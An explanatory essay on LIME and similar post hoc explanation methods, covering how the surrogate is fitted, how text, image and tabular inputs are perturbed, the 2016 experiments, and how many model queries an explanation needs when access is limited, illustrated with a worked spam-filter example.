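# LIME and similar post hoc explanation methods when queries to the model are limited

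## What does it mean to explain a black box by querying it?

A post hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's decision that a separate procedure produces after the model has finished training. One such procedure is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin presented in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Suppose a bank refuses a loan because its model puts the applicant's chance of repaying too low. The applicant wants to know why, and so does the bank's engineer, because the refusal may point to a fault in the model. In a similar example from NIST, the United States standards institute, understanding the decision might help a software designer improve the system, while the applicant might want to learn why the bank refused her or, if it approved her, how to keep her good credit rating.

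Banks increasingly face this problem. *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper on financial regulation from the Bank for International Settlements, describes financial institutions' growing use of AI. It defines explainability as the extent to which a model's output can be explained to a human, and lists deep learning and large language models among the systems whose outputs are often difficult to explain.

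Such a model is usually called a black box because people can see what goes in and what comes out, but cannot see, or cannot follow, what happens in between. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if it is proprietary. The engineer faces only the first obstacle. She can print every weight (the internal numbers set by training) and still not see why this applicant failed. The applicant faces the second obstacle however simple the model is. Even a formula short enough to fit on an index card would be a black box to her as long as the bank kept it secret.

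Both of them can still query the model, which means sending it one input and getting one output back. Suppose the engineer resends the same application with the debt lowered by 2,000 and everything else unchanged, and the estimated chance of repayment rises from 41% to 55% (the figures are invented). Debt evidently counted against this applicant. An altered copy like this is called a perturbation. A single perturbation seldom reveals much, because the fields can interact. For example, lower debt might help only applicants who have held their job for more than a year. So the engineer sends many perturbations, changing several fields at a time, and fits a simple formula to the outputs, perhaps a weighted sum in which debt lowers the estimate and years in the job raise it.

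That formula is a local surrogate, a simple model that approximates the black box near one input. It can't be relied on for an applicant with a very different file. The fields in the formula are its interpretable features. For a text model, these would be words, and for an image model, patches of the image. A person's query budget is the number of queries they can make, given the price of queries, the rate limits and the rules of whoever runs the model.

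### What a surrogate can tell

Ribeiro and colleagues define explaining a prediction as presenting text or pictures that give a qualitative understanding of how the parts of an input relate to the model's output. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as contributing to the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The list doesn't describe the steps the model took to reach its output, but a doctor can compare it with what she knows about flu and decide whether to rely on the prediction.

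Rudin thinks "explanation" is too strong a word for what these methods produce. The user gets a second model, which would make the original unnecessary if the two agreed everywhere. Even close agreement does not show that they use the same information. Her example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. A surrogate could reproduce most of its predictions with a rule about race, wrongly suggesting that the original used race. Rudin would rather call such surrogates summaries of predictions, and in high-stakes settings she would replace the black box with a model that people can read directly.

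Her example also shows why queries are useful. In past decisions, race, age and criminal record are correlated, so a surrogate built from those decisions can easily attribute an outcome to the wrong one. Someone who can query the model can change one field, keep the rest fixed and see whether the output changes. This removes a common source of error that records alone often cannot, though it does not make the surrogate an account of how the model computes its output.

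The standard measure of a surrogate is its fidelity, which is how closely its outputs match those of the black box. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes fidelity from accuracy, which is how closely outputs match the truth, such as whether a borrower repaid. A surrogate with high fidelity to a bad credit model will reproduce that model's mistakes, which is what the engineer needs if she is looking for them.

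### One decision or the whole model

Guidotti and colleagues also divide explanation by scope. The model explanation problem is to find a comprehensible model that imitates the black box over all its inputs. The outcome explanation problem is only to give the reasons for the output on one particular input. The applicant's question is of the second kind. The engineer may have questions of both kinds, since she has to deal with this complaint and also judge whether the model is fit to handle next month's applications.

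Ribeiro and colleagues point out that features which matter to a model globally may not matter locally, and the reverse. Income might be the most important field across all the bank's customers but play no part in the refusal of a well-paid applicant who missed three payments last year. They also distinguish trusting a single prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. To help users decide whether to trust a model, they propose showing them a set of explained predictions chosen to represent its behaviour.

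According to *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), sets of rules that try to capture an entire black box are often too inaccurate or simplistic, or too complex for people to read. Starting with single decisions is more practical because a short formula is more likely to be right about a small region. But the formula covers only that region, so when the next applicant complains, the engineer generally has to build another surrogate with another round of queries.

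### Asking the model and looking inside it

Explanation methods also differ in the access they require. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) treats the distinction between model-specific methods, which work only on a particular kind of model, and model-agnostic ones, which work on any, as crucial. Many model-specific methods for neural networks use the gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast the output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. With the network's weights, a computer can calculate the whole list in one pass through the network and back. Someone without the weights has to estimate it from the model's outputs. If the input is a form with 20 numerical fields, estimating the gradient by changing one field at a time takes 21 queries, one for the original form and one for each altered field.

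LIME is model-agnostic and needs only a model's outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted a method that could explain any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes), including kinds not yet invented, and that would let practitioners compare quite different models on equal terms. These are mostly the concerns of people who build or choose models. LIME also seems well suited to the applicant, who cannot see inside the model, but it replaces access to the weights with another kind of access, the ability to keep querying the model.

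### The engineer and the applicant

The engineer can query the model easily because it runs on the bank's own machines. Each perturbed application takes a little computing time, and no one receives or loses a loan because of it. She sees the estimated probability, so she can notice when changing a field shifts the estimate without reversing the decision. She probably also has the training data, from which she can learn what plausible applications look like. Guidotti and colleagues remark that the original training data are generally unknown in real life, but that most of the methods in their survey use them anyway.

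The applicant can submit only one form, and she gets back a refusal, perhaps with a sentence of reasons. To test what would have changed the outcome, she would have to submit applications containing false information. She can't honestly apply again until her circumstances change, and by then the bank may have changed its model. She also may not know all the inputs, because the bank may have added information from a credit bureau to what she wrote.

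Asking a second lender is a weak substitute for querying the first, because the answer describes the second lender's model. Guidotti and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 credit records in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least fifty points among Experian, TransUnion and Equifax.

An in-house model is one that its owner can query, and a remote model is one that people can query only by sending inputs to a provider's servers through a service interface (API). Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, describe the remote situation in its simplest form. The user sends an input, receives a label such as 0 or 1, and learns nothing about the model's architecture, weights or training data. They also assume, as security researchers do, that the user has no reason to trust the server. Their main result, a proof that a provider can attach a harmless-looking explanation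 to a discriminatory decision, depends on that assumption. Their everyday example of a remote model is Facebook's system for choosing advertisements, which users can probe only through their own profile data and the advertisements they then see.

Even an expert can be remote from the model. Rudin mentions companies that charge for individual predictions, and if a bank buys its credit scores this way, its own engineer is remote and the bank pays for every query. Researchers, journalists and regulators who test somebody else's model may also be remote. They can have far more queries than the applicant, who submits a single form, but still far fewer than the model's owner. The two people in the loan case are therefore best taken as the ends of a scale.

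### The objection of 2019

Guidotti and colleagues had already noticed that access to the model might matter. They raised the question of whether one may "query the black box at will" or has only a fixed set of past decisions to work from, and listed it among the variants of the problem that the literature generally did not address. They did not pursue it because they found too little material to survey.

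Le Merrer and Trédan objected in 2019 that the number of queries to the black box is "assumed to be unbounded by LIME and others", which permits virtually exhaustive querying. For the "others" they cited a tool that tests software for discrimination, and a revised version of the paper also refers to SHAP, which divides a model's output among its input features. In the 2019 text, they wrote that free querying makes such methods suitable for designers who inspect in-house models, which sounds almost like a recommendation. The journal version, Le Merrer and Trédan (2020), is stricter, stating that the assumption "reduces their applicability to the inspection of in-house models by their designers".

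If that is right, the methods fail where the public needs them most. Le Merrer and Trédan find explanation promising for a creator who is debugging a model during training, but argue that the remote case is where society asks for transparency. The law has moved in the same direction, toward explanations for the applicant. Shortly before the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, Guidotti and colleagues wrote that it would, to some extent, create a right to "meaningful explanations of the logic involved" in automated decisions, though they added that legal scholars disagreed about the right's real scope.

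A more defensible reading of "unbounded" is that these methods treat queries as free, so nothing in their design keeps the number within what an outsider could send. The word can't be literal, because a procedure that finishes has sent a finite number of queries. Even the model's owner usually can't query every possible input, since a form with 20 yes-or-no fields has 1,048,576 possible versions, and one with 40 has more than a trillion.

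On that reading, the objection combines two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is about how many queries the methods need before the explanation is worth having, and the second is about how many queries an outsider gets and how much information each answer contains. If a method needed 200 queries and a service sold 10,000 for a few dollars, the objection would fail for users of that service, but the refused applicant with her one form would be no better off. If the method needed a million, even a paying customer might have to give up. Researchers can test the first claim by counting queries and checking the resulting explanations, and the second by looking at what providers charge, permit and return.

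## How does LIME turn a model's answers into an explanation?

LIME sends its N perturbations to the model in a single batch, stores the outputs, and fits the surrogate without querying the model again. Ribeiro and colleagues' pseudocode is only about ten lines long and leaves several choices to the user or programmer, including what counts as a part of the input, how to alter it, and how many parts the explanation may include.

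### Masks, queries and weights

A text classifier may first turn each word into several hundred numbers, and nobody could read an explanation written in those numbers. LIME therefore describes each input in two ways. The first description, x, is whatever the model takes in. The second, x′, is a list of ones and zeros with an entry for each interpretable feature, such as whether a particular word is present. For an unaltered message, every entry is 1 because every word is present.

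A mask, z′, is that list with some of the ones changed to zeros at random. LIME converts the mask into an input that the model can accept, z, for example by deleting the words marked 0, and sends it to the model. Each mask uses one query. The output, f(z), is normally the probability of the class being explained, although Ribeiro and colleagues also allow a yes or no, which carries less information. Each class gets its own surrogate, but explaining several classes need not take more queries, because the LIME software package gets the probabilities of all classes from each query and uses the same perturbations for every class.

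Some perturbations keep most of the original and others keep almost nothing. A message with one word missing is better evidence about the original than a message with nearly every word missing, so LIME gives each perturbation a weight:

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D(x, z) is the distance between the original x and the perturbation z, and σ is the kernel width, which controls how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. A perturbation identical to the original has a weight of 1. The weight is 0.37 at a distance of σ and 0.02 at 2σ. For text, the 2016 paper suggests cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers. For images, it suggests straight-line distance.

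No theory determines the kernel width σ. Gruber and Kopper, in *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, list the definition of the neighbourhood as one of the method's arbitrary settings. The choice can greatly affect the explanation. When Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, varied the kernel width for one document, the word "came" counted against the prediction at a width of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width. The textbook chapter *LIME* recommends trying several widths and judging whether the explanations make sense, and its author has no better advice to give.

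### What the fit minimises

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an input x as

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

The explanation is ξ(x), the black box is f, and g is a candidate surrogate from G, the family of models simple enough to show to a person. G could contain decision trees or rule lists, but in the paper it contains only linear models, which multiply each mask entry by a weight and add the results. "Argmin" means the member of G that makes the expression in brackets smallest.

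That expression has two parts. L is the loss, a measure of how badly the surrogate imitates the black box near x:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

For each perturbation, LIME squares the difference between the model's output f(z) and the surrogate's output g(z′) and multiplies the square by the perturbation's weight. It then adds up the results for all N perturbations. The model receives z, the altered text or image, while the surrogate receives only the mask z′.

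Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For a tree it might be the depth, and for a linear model the number of nonzero weights. The paper sets the penalty to zero if the surrogate uses at most K features and to infinity if it uses more. The user picks K based on how long an explanation a reader can take in.

Finding the best K features exactly would mean trying every combination, and there are more than 10 billion ways to choose 10 words out of 50. Ribeiro and colleagues approximate the search with Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights. When the penalty is high enough, all the weights are zero. As LIME lowers it, features enter the formula roughly in order of usefulness, and LIME stops when K have entered. Lasso also shrinks the weights of the chosen features, so LIME discards those weights and computes new ones by least squares, which minimises L without the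 penalty. All of this fitting uses the stored outputs and needs no further queries.

The current software selects features differently from the paper. According to the LIME documentation, by default it adds features one at a time for explanations of up to six features, and for longer explanations it fits all the features and keeps those with the largest weights. The final fit is a ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on the squared weights. Mardaoui and Garreau treat this penalty as negligible at the default settings, because the loss is a sum over thousands of perturbations while the penalty does not grow with their number.

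### A spam filter and a message of three words

Suppose a spam filter reads the message "free prize meeting" and computes the probability of spam as

f = 0.1 + 0.5 free + 0.2 prize − 0.1 meeting + 0.2 (free × prize)

where each word stands for 1 if the message contains it and 0 if it does not. The last term adds 0.2 only when "free" and "prize" occur together. Someone who can merely query the filter doesn't know any of this. Three words allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 masks, which is few enough to send them all.

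| Mask (free, prize, meeting) | Message sent | Filter | Surrogate | Filter minus surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | free prize meeting | 0.9 | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| 1, 1, 0 | free prize | 1.0 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| 1, 0, 1 | free meeting | 0.5 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| 1, 0, 0 | free | 0.6 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| 0, 1, 1 | prize meeting | 0.2 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| 0, 1, 0 | prize | 0.3 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| 0, 0, 1 | meeting | 0.0 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
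| 0, 0, 0 | (empty) | 0.1 | 0.05 | +0.05 |

The surrogate in the table comes from least squares with all eight masks weighted equally. In this balanced set, a word's weight is just the average output of the messages that contain it minus the average output of those that don't. The four messages with "free" average 0.75 and the four without it average 0.15, so its weight is 0.6. For "prize" the averages are 0.6 and 0.3, which gives 0.3, and for "meeting" they are 0.4 and 0.5, which gives −0.1. The intercept, the constant in the formula, then has to bring the surrogate's average up to the filter's overall average of 0.45. Each word is present in half the messages, so the three weights contribute (0.6 + 0.3 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.4 on average, and the intercept is 0.05. The explanation is therefore

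g = 0.05 + 0.6 free + 0.3 prize − 0.1 meeting

For the full message, the surrogate returns 0.05 + 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.85, and the filter returns 0.9. They differ because the filter adds a 0.2 bonus when a message contains both "free" and "prize", and a weighted sum of single words has no term for a pair. Least squares has to spread the bonus over the two words. The nearest weighted sum to free × prize is −0.25 + 0.5 free + 0.5 prize. Multiplied by 0.2, this adds 0.1 to the weight of each word and subtracts 0.05 from the intercept, so a message with both words gets 0.15 of the bonus instead of 0.2.

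More queries would not close the gap, because every mask has already been queried. This part of LIME's error comes from the form of the surrogate. The rest comes from sampling masks at random, and only that part shrinks as the query budget grows.

The explanation is still good by the usual measure, R², which the LIME package returns with each explanation. It accounts for about 98% of the variation in the filter's outputs. A reader would correctly learn that "free" matters most and that "meeting" counts slightly against spam. But she would not learn that "prize" raises the filter's output by 0.2 without "free" and by 0.4 with it. The surrogate also returns −0.05 for the message "meeting", which is impossible as a probability, because the fit does not restrict its outputs to between 0 and 1.

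Weighting by closeness changes the numbers a little. With the default formula for text that Mardaoui and Garreau describe, the full message has a weight of 1, a message with one word missing 0.76, a message with two missing 0.24, and the empty message almost nothing. Weighted least squares on the same eight outputs gives "free" 0.65, "prize" 0.35 and "meeting" −0.10, with an intercept of −0.03. The surrogate now fits better near the original message and worse far from it. It returns 0.88 for the full message, much closer to 0.9, but its error on the message "meeting" grows from 0.05 to 0.12.

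If the user sets K = 2, again with equal weights, Lasso selects "free" first and "prize" second. Just before "meeting" would enter, the penalty has shrunk their weights to 0.5 and 0.2, and the final least-squares step restores them to 0.6 and 0.3. The intercept becomes zero, so the two-word surrogate returns exactly 0.9 for the full message. This matches the model's score only by coincidence, because the error from leaving out "meeting" cancels the error from the pair. Over all eight messages, the total squared error doubles from 0.02 to 0.04. Agreement on a single input is therefore weak evidence that a surrogate matches the model's behaviour around it.

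### How LIME perturbs text, images and tables

A longer text has too many possible masks to send them all, so LIME samples them. According to Mardaoui and Garreau, the software first picks at random how many different words to remove, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then picks which words. It removes every occurrence of a chosen word, such as all ten uses of "good" in a review. That suits a classifier that only counts words. For one that uses word order, the LIME package has a setting that treats each position separately and puts a placeholder where the word was.

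For images, the interpretable features are superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) explain in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* that the software independently paints over each patch with a probability of one half, using the patch's average colour unless the user chooses a fixed one. In an example from the 2016 paper, Google's Inception network gave a picture probabilities of 0.32 for "electric guitar" and 0.24 for "acoustic guitar". The patches that LIME picked out for the wrong answer, "electric guitar", included the fretboard, which made the mistake understandable.

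Because of the coin tosses, the "local" neighbourhood that LIME samples around an image consists mostly of badly damaged images. If an image has 50 patches, nearly all the perturbations have between 15 and 35 of them painted over, and practically none has only one missing. In a text of 50 different words, by contrast, about one perturbation in 50 has a single word missing. Under the default weights, an image with half its patches missing still counts about half as much as the original.

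Such images are rare in training data. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) criticises LIME's perturbations as unrealistic and proposes filling the gaps with plausible synthetic content. Painting a patch with its average colour can also fail to hide it, as might happen with a stretch of clear sky. Garreau and Mardaoui note that if the replacement resembles the original, the patch can get a weight near zero even though the model relies on it. *LIMEcraft* (2021) found the division into patches unacceptable for noisy images and partly covered objects, so it lets users draw the patches by hand.

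Tables need a different approach from deleting words, because the model would not accept a loan application with the income deleted. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the software handles numerical columns. LIME divides each column into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. To make a perturbation, it picks a bin at random for each column and draws a value from a bell curve with the mean and spread of the training data in that bin, cut off at the bin's edges. The mask entry is 1 if the new value falls in the same bin as the original. If the refused applicant's income is in the lowest quarter, the interpretable feature is "income in the lowest quarter", and a weight of −0.2 would mean that being in that quarter, rather than in another, lowers the estimated chance of repayment by 0.2. For categorical columns, such as type of housing,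 the software draws each category as often as it occurs in the training data.

The tabular version therefore needs facts about the training data before it sends its first query. The LIME package requires either the data or a summary of their means, spreads, ranges and frequencies, and an outsider often has neither.

Garreau and von Luxburg point out that the sample keeps none of the correlations in the training data, because the software draws each column separately. A perturbed loan application could therefore describe a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. They also show that the explanation depends only on which bins the original's values fall into. Two applicants in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, but a small change in income that crosses a bin boundary can produce a completely different one.

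Most of these perturbed applications are far from the original. On average, three-quarters of the columns fall in a different bin. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) describes the resulting sample as more global than local and adds that weighting by distance counterbalances this. At the default setting, however, the weighting is weak. The kernel width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, which gives a weight of 0.41 to an application that differs from the original in every column and 1 to an application that matches it in every column.

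### The experiments of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME with an example in which accuracy was misleading. They trained a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in 20 newsgroups, a collection of online discussions. It classified 94% of the held-out posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. O'Reilly's *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)* identifies the word as part of the message header. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection, which the test could not reveal because the held-out posts shared it.

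The 2016 paper tested whether LIME finds the right features by using models whose important features were already known. The researchers used 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, splitting each set into 1,600 for training and 400 for testing. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any review, then counted how many of those words appeared in ten-word explanations. LIME recovered more than 90% of them on average for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. A greedy method, which removes the most influential words one by one until the prediction changes, did much worse on decision trees, where removing a single word often has no effect. LIME used 15,000 perturbations per explanation in these tests. The results are encouraging, but they cover only models that people could already read, and they don't measure how accurate the weights LIME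 assigns to words are.

A second test simulated a user deciding whether to trust a prediction. The researchers marked a random 25% of the words as untrustworthy and defined a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those words changed it. The simulated user saw only the explanation and rejected the prediction if deleting the marked words from the surrogate's sum changed the surrogate's prediction. The researchers measured the user's decisions with F1 scores, which combine the share of trustworthy predictions the user accepted with the share of accepted predictions that were trustworthy. Across four kinds of classifier and both sets of reviews, LIME scored between 91.8 and 96.7 out of 100. Parzen, which fits a smooth approximation to the whole classifier and uses its gradient, scored between 81.7 and 94.3. The greedy method scored between 45.0 and 58.1, and choosing words at random scored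 about 14.

The comparisons with greedy and random explanations overstate LIME's advantage. Those explanations carry no weights, so the simulated user rejected a prediction whenever any marked word appeared in the explanation. With a quarter of all words marked, ten randomly chosen words include at least one marked word about 94% of the time, so the user rejects nearly every prediction. Parzen is a fairer comparison, and LIME's lead over it was smaller, at under two points for the random forest trained on book reviews.

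In a third simulation, the user chose between two random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees) whose accuracy was almost the same on validation data but differed by at least five percentage points on test data. The researchers had added ten artificial words that were informative in the training and validation data but useless in the test data. The simulated user marked the artificial words that appeared in the explanations and preferred the forest with fewer untrustworthy predictions. Over 800 runs, LIME led to the better forest more often than the greedy method did. Choosing reviews whose explanations covered many important words without repeating them, a procedure called submodular pick, improved the results further.

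The first test with people used Christianity and atheism again. The researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each worker compared two classifiers, one trained on the original posts and one on posts from which the researchers had removed many of the misleading words. The original classifier scored higher on held-out posts, 94.0% against 88.6%, but on a new set of 819 web pages for each subject, it scored 57.3% and the cleaned one 69.0%. The workers saw six posts with explanations of six words each and had to say which classifier would do better in the real world. The researchers tested each combination of methods with 100 workers, who chose well with every combination, even with the greedy method, but did best with LIME and submodular pick.

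Other workers then tried to repair the worse classifier by crossing out words that seemed irrelevant. Ten people each looked at ten explained posts, and the researchers retrained the classifier once for each person. Five new people worked on each of the ten resulting classifiers, and five more on each of those, which produced 250 classifiers after three rounds. Accuracy on the web pages rose even though none of the workers knew the pages existed. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. With submodular pick, the workers removed about 200 words along each three-round path, and at least half of them agreed on 174 of those words.

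The best-known of the tests used photographs of wolves and huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it predicted "wolf" for any picture with snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, and asked the students whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. Then they showed the same pictures with LIME's explanations and asked again. The number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

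The paper describes its sample as small. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, so some of the change may come from having longer to think. Finally, superpixels show this particular fault very well, because snow fills whole patches of a photograph.

In these experiments, and in the running-time tests, the people using LIME control the model or work with someone who does. Explaining a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees took less than three seconds on a laptop with N = 5,000 samples, or under 0.6 milliseconds per query. Explaining one image took around ten minutes for the Inception network. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the running time depends on N and the time the model needs for each output, not on the size of the dataset. They treat the burden of querying the model as computing time and suggest reducing it with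 faster hardware and parallel processing. They leave the appropriate number of samples to future work.

### What the surrogate can miss

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that any choice of surrogate and interpretable features has drawbacks. One of the two they name is that a model may be strongly non-linear even close to the input, in which case no weighted sum describes it faithfully. Suppose a filter flags a message only if it contains exactly one of the words "invoice" and "urgent". If all four combinations of the two words are weighted equally, the average output is 0.5 whether or not the message contains "invoice", and the same is true of "urgent". LIME would therefore give both words a weight of zero, even though the filter's output depends only on them.

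A milder case is a model that responds only when several parts appear together. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a simple detector that returns 1 if a certain shape is visible and 0 otherwise. When the shape covers p patches, each patch gets a weight of about 1 / 2^(p−1). With two patches, each gets a half, which is how the bonus for "free" and "prize" split. With five, each gets only a sixteenth, even though covering any one of them is enough to switch the detector off. LIME still picks out the right patches, but it makes each look much less important than it is.

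Theoretical results for LIME are more favourable when the model is simple. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, with enough perturbations, the tabular version explains a linear model with weights proportional to its true coefficients and assigns zero weight to columns the model does not use. For models that divide the data into boxes, such as decision trees, they found that LIME can produce misleading artefacts.

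The other drawback is that the chosen features may not be able to express what the model does. The paper's example is a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Sepia is a property of the whole picture, so no list of present and absent patches can describe it. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the many later variants, still lists over-simple surrogates and inadequate features among the causes of poor fidelity.

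Ribeiro and colleagues propose guarding against unfaithful explanations by measuring how well the surrogate fits the perturbations and showing the user the result. This needs no extra queries, and it would reveal the poor fit for the "invoice" and "urgent" filter, where the surrogate explains none of the variation. It helps much less with the sepia model. If LIME fills each hidden patch with the patch's average colour, every perturbation is still sepia, and the model should keep returning "retro" with high probability. A surrogate with a high intercept and no weights would then match nearly every output and leave the user with an empty explanation. To discover the role of colour, the user would have to choose new features that vary it and send another batch of queries.

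## How many queries does one LIME explanation need?

According to its documentation, LIME sends 5,000 queries by default to explain one prediction about a text or a table row, and 1,000 for one about an image. The user can set N, the number of perturbations, to any other whole number, and Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 in one test. The user fixes N before the first query, so Le Merrer and Trédan's word "unbounded" misdescribes the algorithm.

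The expression that LIME minimises has no term for the number of queries, and nothing in the procedure checks whether 500 queries would have been enough. Mardaoui and Garreau attribute LIME's popularity partly to its being "sufficient to be able to query f a large number of times", where f is the model being explained. Garreau and von Luxburg conclude from their theory that users should make N, the number of queries, as large as possible to avoid unstable explanations. This is sensible advice when a query takes a fraction of a millisecond on one's own computer, but it doesn't help someone who pays for each query decide when to stop.

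Later researchers mostly share this attitude. Knab and colleagues surveyed 48 variants of LIME and sorted them by the problems they address. Twenty deal with instability and only three with efficiency. The survey defines efficiency as the time it takes to produce an explanation, so even those three treat the burden as computational. Knab and colleagues also note that improving stability can reduce efficiency.

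### Exhausting the masks and exhausting the model

The number of interpretable features determines whether 5,000 queries amount to the virtually exhaustive querying that Le Merrer and Trédan described. With 10 features, "exhaustive" is a fair description of 5,000 queries. An image with 10 patches has 2^10 = 1,024 possible masks. If LIME keeps each patch with probability 1/2, 5,000 draws will produce all but about eight of these masks on average, and the default of 1,000 draws will produce about 640. For a text with 10 different words, 5,000 draws produce about 950 of the 1,024 masks.

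But the number of masks doubles with every added feature, reaching about 1.15 × 10^18 for 60 features. A sample of 5,000 covers about four masks in every million billion. Querying the model on every mask would take more than 36,000 years at a million queries a second. LIME works on longer inputs only because it can estimate 60 weights without querying most of the masks.

Tabular inputs are harder to cover exhaustively than the number of masks suggests. Each numerical column keeps its original bin only one time in four, so masks that keep most of the columns are rarely drawn. With 10 columns, 5,000 draws produce about 640 of the 1,024 possible masks, but only about 17 of the 176 that keep seven or more columns and are therefore most like the original. Draws with the same mask can also produce different queries, because the software picks a random value within each bin. For example, two perturbed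 loan applications with the same mask might have incomes of 21,000 and 24,000 and get different outputs from the bank's model.

The masks of one input usually cover only a tiny fraction of the inputs a model accepts. The message "free prize meeting" has eight masks, but a filter with a vocabulary of 10,000 words accepts a trillion three-word messages. Querying all eight masks determines the surrogate for this message but reveals nothing about how the filter treats "urgent invoice attached". The masks cover every possible input only in special cases, such as a form made up entirely of yes-or-no fields, where every possible form is the original with some answers flipped.

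### The spam message on four queries

A surrogate with three words and an intercept has four unknowns, so least squares needs at least four queries to determine it. In general, it needs one more query than there are features, or 61 for a text with 60 different words. But the result can depend heavily on which queries they are. The spam filter described earlier gives these surrogates:

| Messages sent | free | prize | meeting | Intercept |
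|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full message and the three versions with one word missing | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| The empty message and the three single words | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| The full message, "free", "prize" and the empty message | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| All eight messages, equally weighted | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.05 |

In the first row, deleting "free" lowers the filter's output from 0.9 to 0.2. That drop of 0.7 includes the 0.2 bonus for having "free" and "prize" together, and deleting "prize" loses the same bonus. In the second row, no message contains both words, so the bonus never appears. Both calculations are correct, but the first surrogate describes the effect of removing words from the full message, while the second describes the effect of adding words to an empty one.

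The third row is worse because it gives "meeting" the wrong sign. The filter always lowers its output by 0.1 when "meeting" is present, but in these four messages the word occurs only where "free" and "prize" occur together, so least squares attributes the bonus to it. Of the 70 ways to choose four of the eight messages, 58 determine a surrogate, and four of those 58 make "meeting" count in favour of spam. All 58 give "free" the largest positive weight, so a user who only wants to know which word counts most towards spam could stop at four queries.

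She could not find the other errors by checking the surrogate's fit. A surrogate with four unknowns can match four outputs exactly, so R² is 1 in each of the first three rows. Yet the second surrogate returns 0.7 for the full message, where the filter returns 0.9. When N is barely larger than the number of unknowns, a good fit to the perturbations is weak evidence that the surrogate matches the filter on other inputs.

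Without the bonus for the pair, the filter would be a plain weighted sum, and all 58 choices would recover it exactly. The number of queries LIME needs therefore depends on both the number of interpretable features and how far the model departs from a weighted sum of them. An outsider usually doesn't know the size of that departure before she starts.

### Why two runs disagree

The filter in this example always gives the same message the same probability, but LIME's explanation can still change from one run to the next because each run draws different masks. For tables, each run also draws different values within the bins. For images, the software divides the picture into patches using a random seed unless the user supplies one, so a second run may explain different patches.

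Limiting the explanation to K features can make small differences between runs look large. If the fifth and sixth features have nearly equal weights, a five-feature explanation may include one of them on the first run and the other on the second. The user can prevent this variation by fixing the random seeds, so that LIME draws the same perturbations every time, but this does not remove any error caused by that particular sample.

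The usual theory of least squares gives a rough idea of the size of this error. If LIME makes masks by tossing coins and weights them equally, the standard error of each weight (its typical distance from the value that endless sampling would give) is about

2s / √N

where s is the typical gap between the model's output and the surrogate's. In the spam example s is 0.05, so 100 random queries give a standard error of 0.01 and 5,000 give 0.0014. For a less regular model with s = 0.2, the figures are 0.04 and about 0.006. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many queries.

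This formula holds when N is much larger than the number of features, and it does not otherwise depend on that number. A long text therefore does not necessarily need many queries, but it is more likely to have words with almost equal weights, and ranking those correctly does take many. With s = 0.2, a difference of 0.02 between two weights reaches twice its standard error at about 3,200 queries, and a difference of 0.01 does so at about 12,800. The default of 5,000 queries can therefore be more than enough to find the most important word but too few to rank the minor ones.

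### What the weights converge to

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, gave the first theoretical analysis of how LIME behaves as N grows. They studied a slightly simplified version of LIME for tabular data, applied to linear models. They proved that the surrogate's weights converge to fixed values proportional to the model's true coefficients, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

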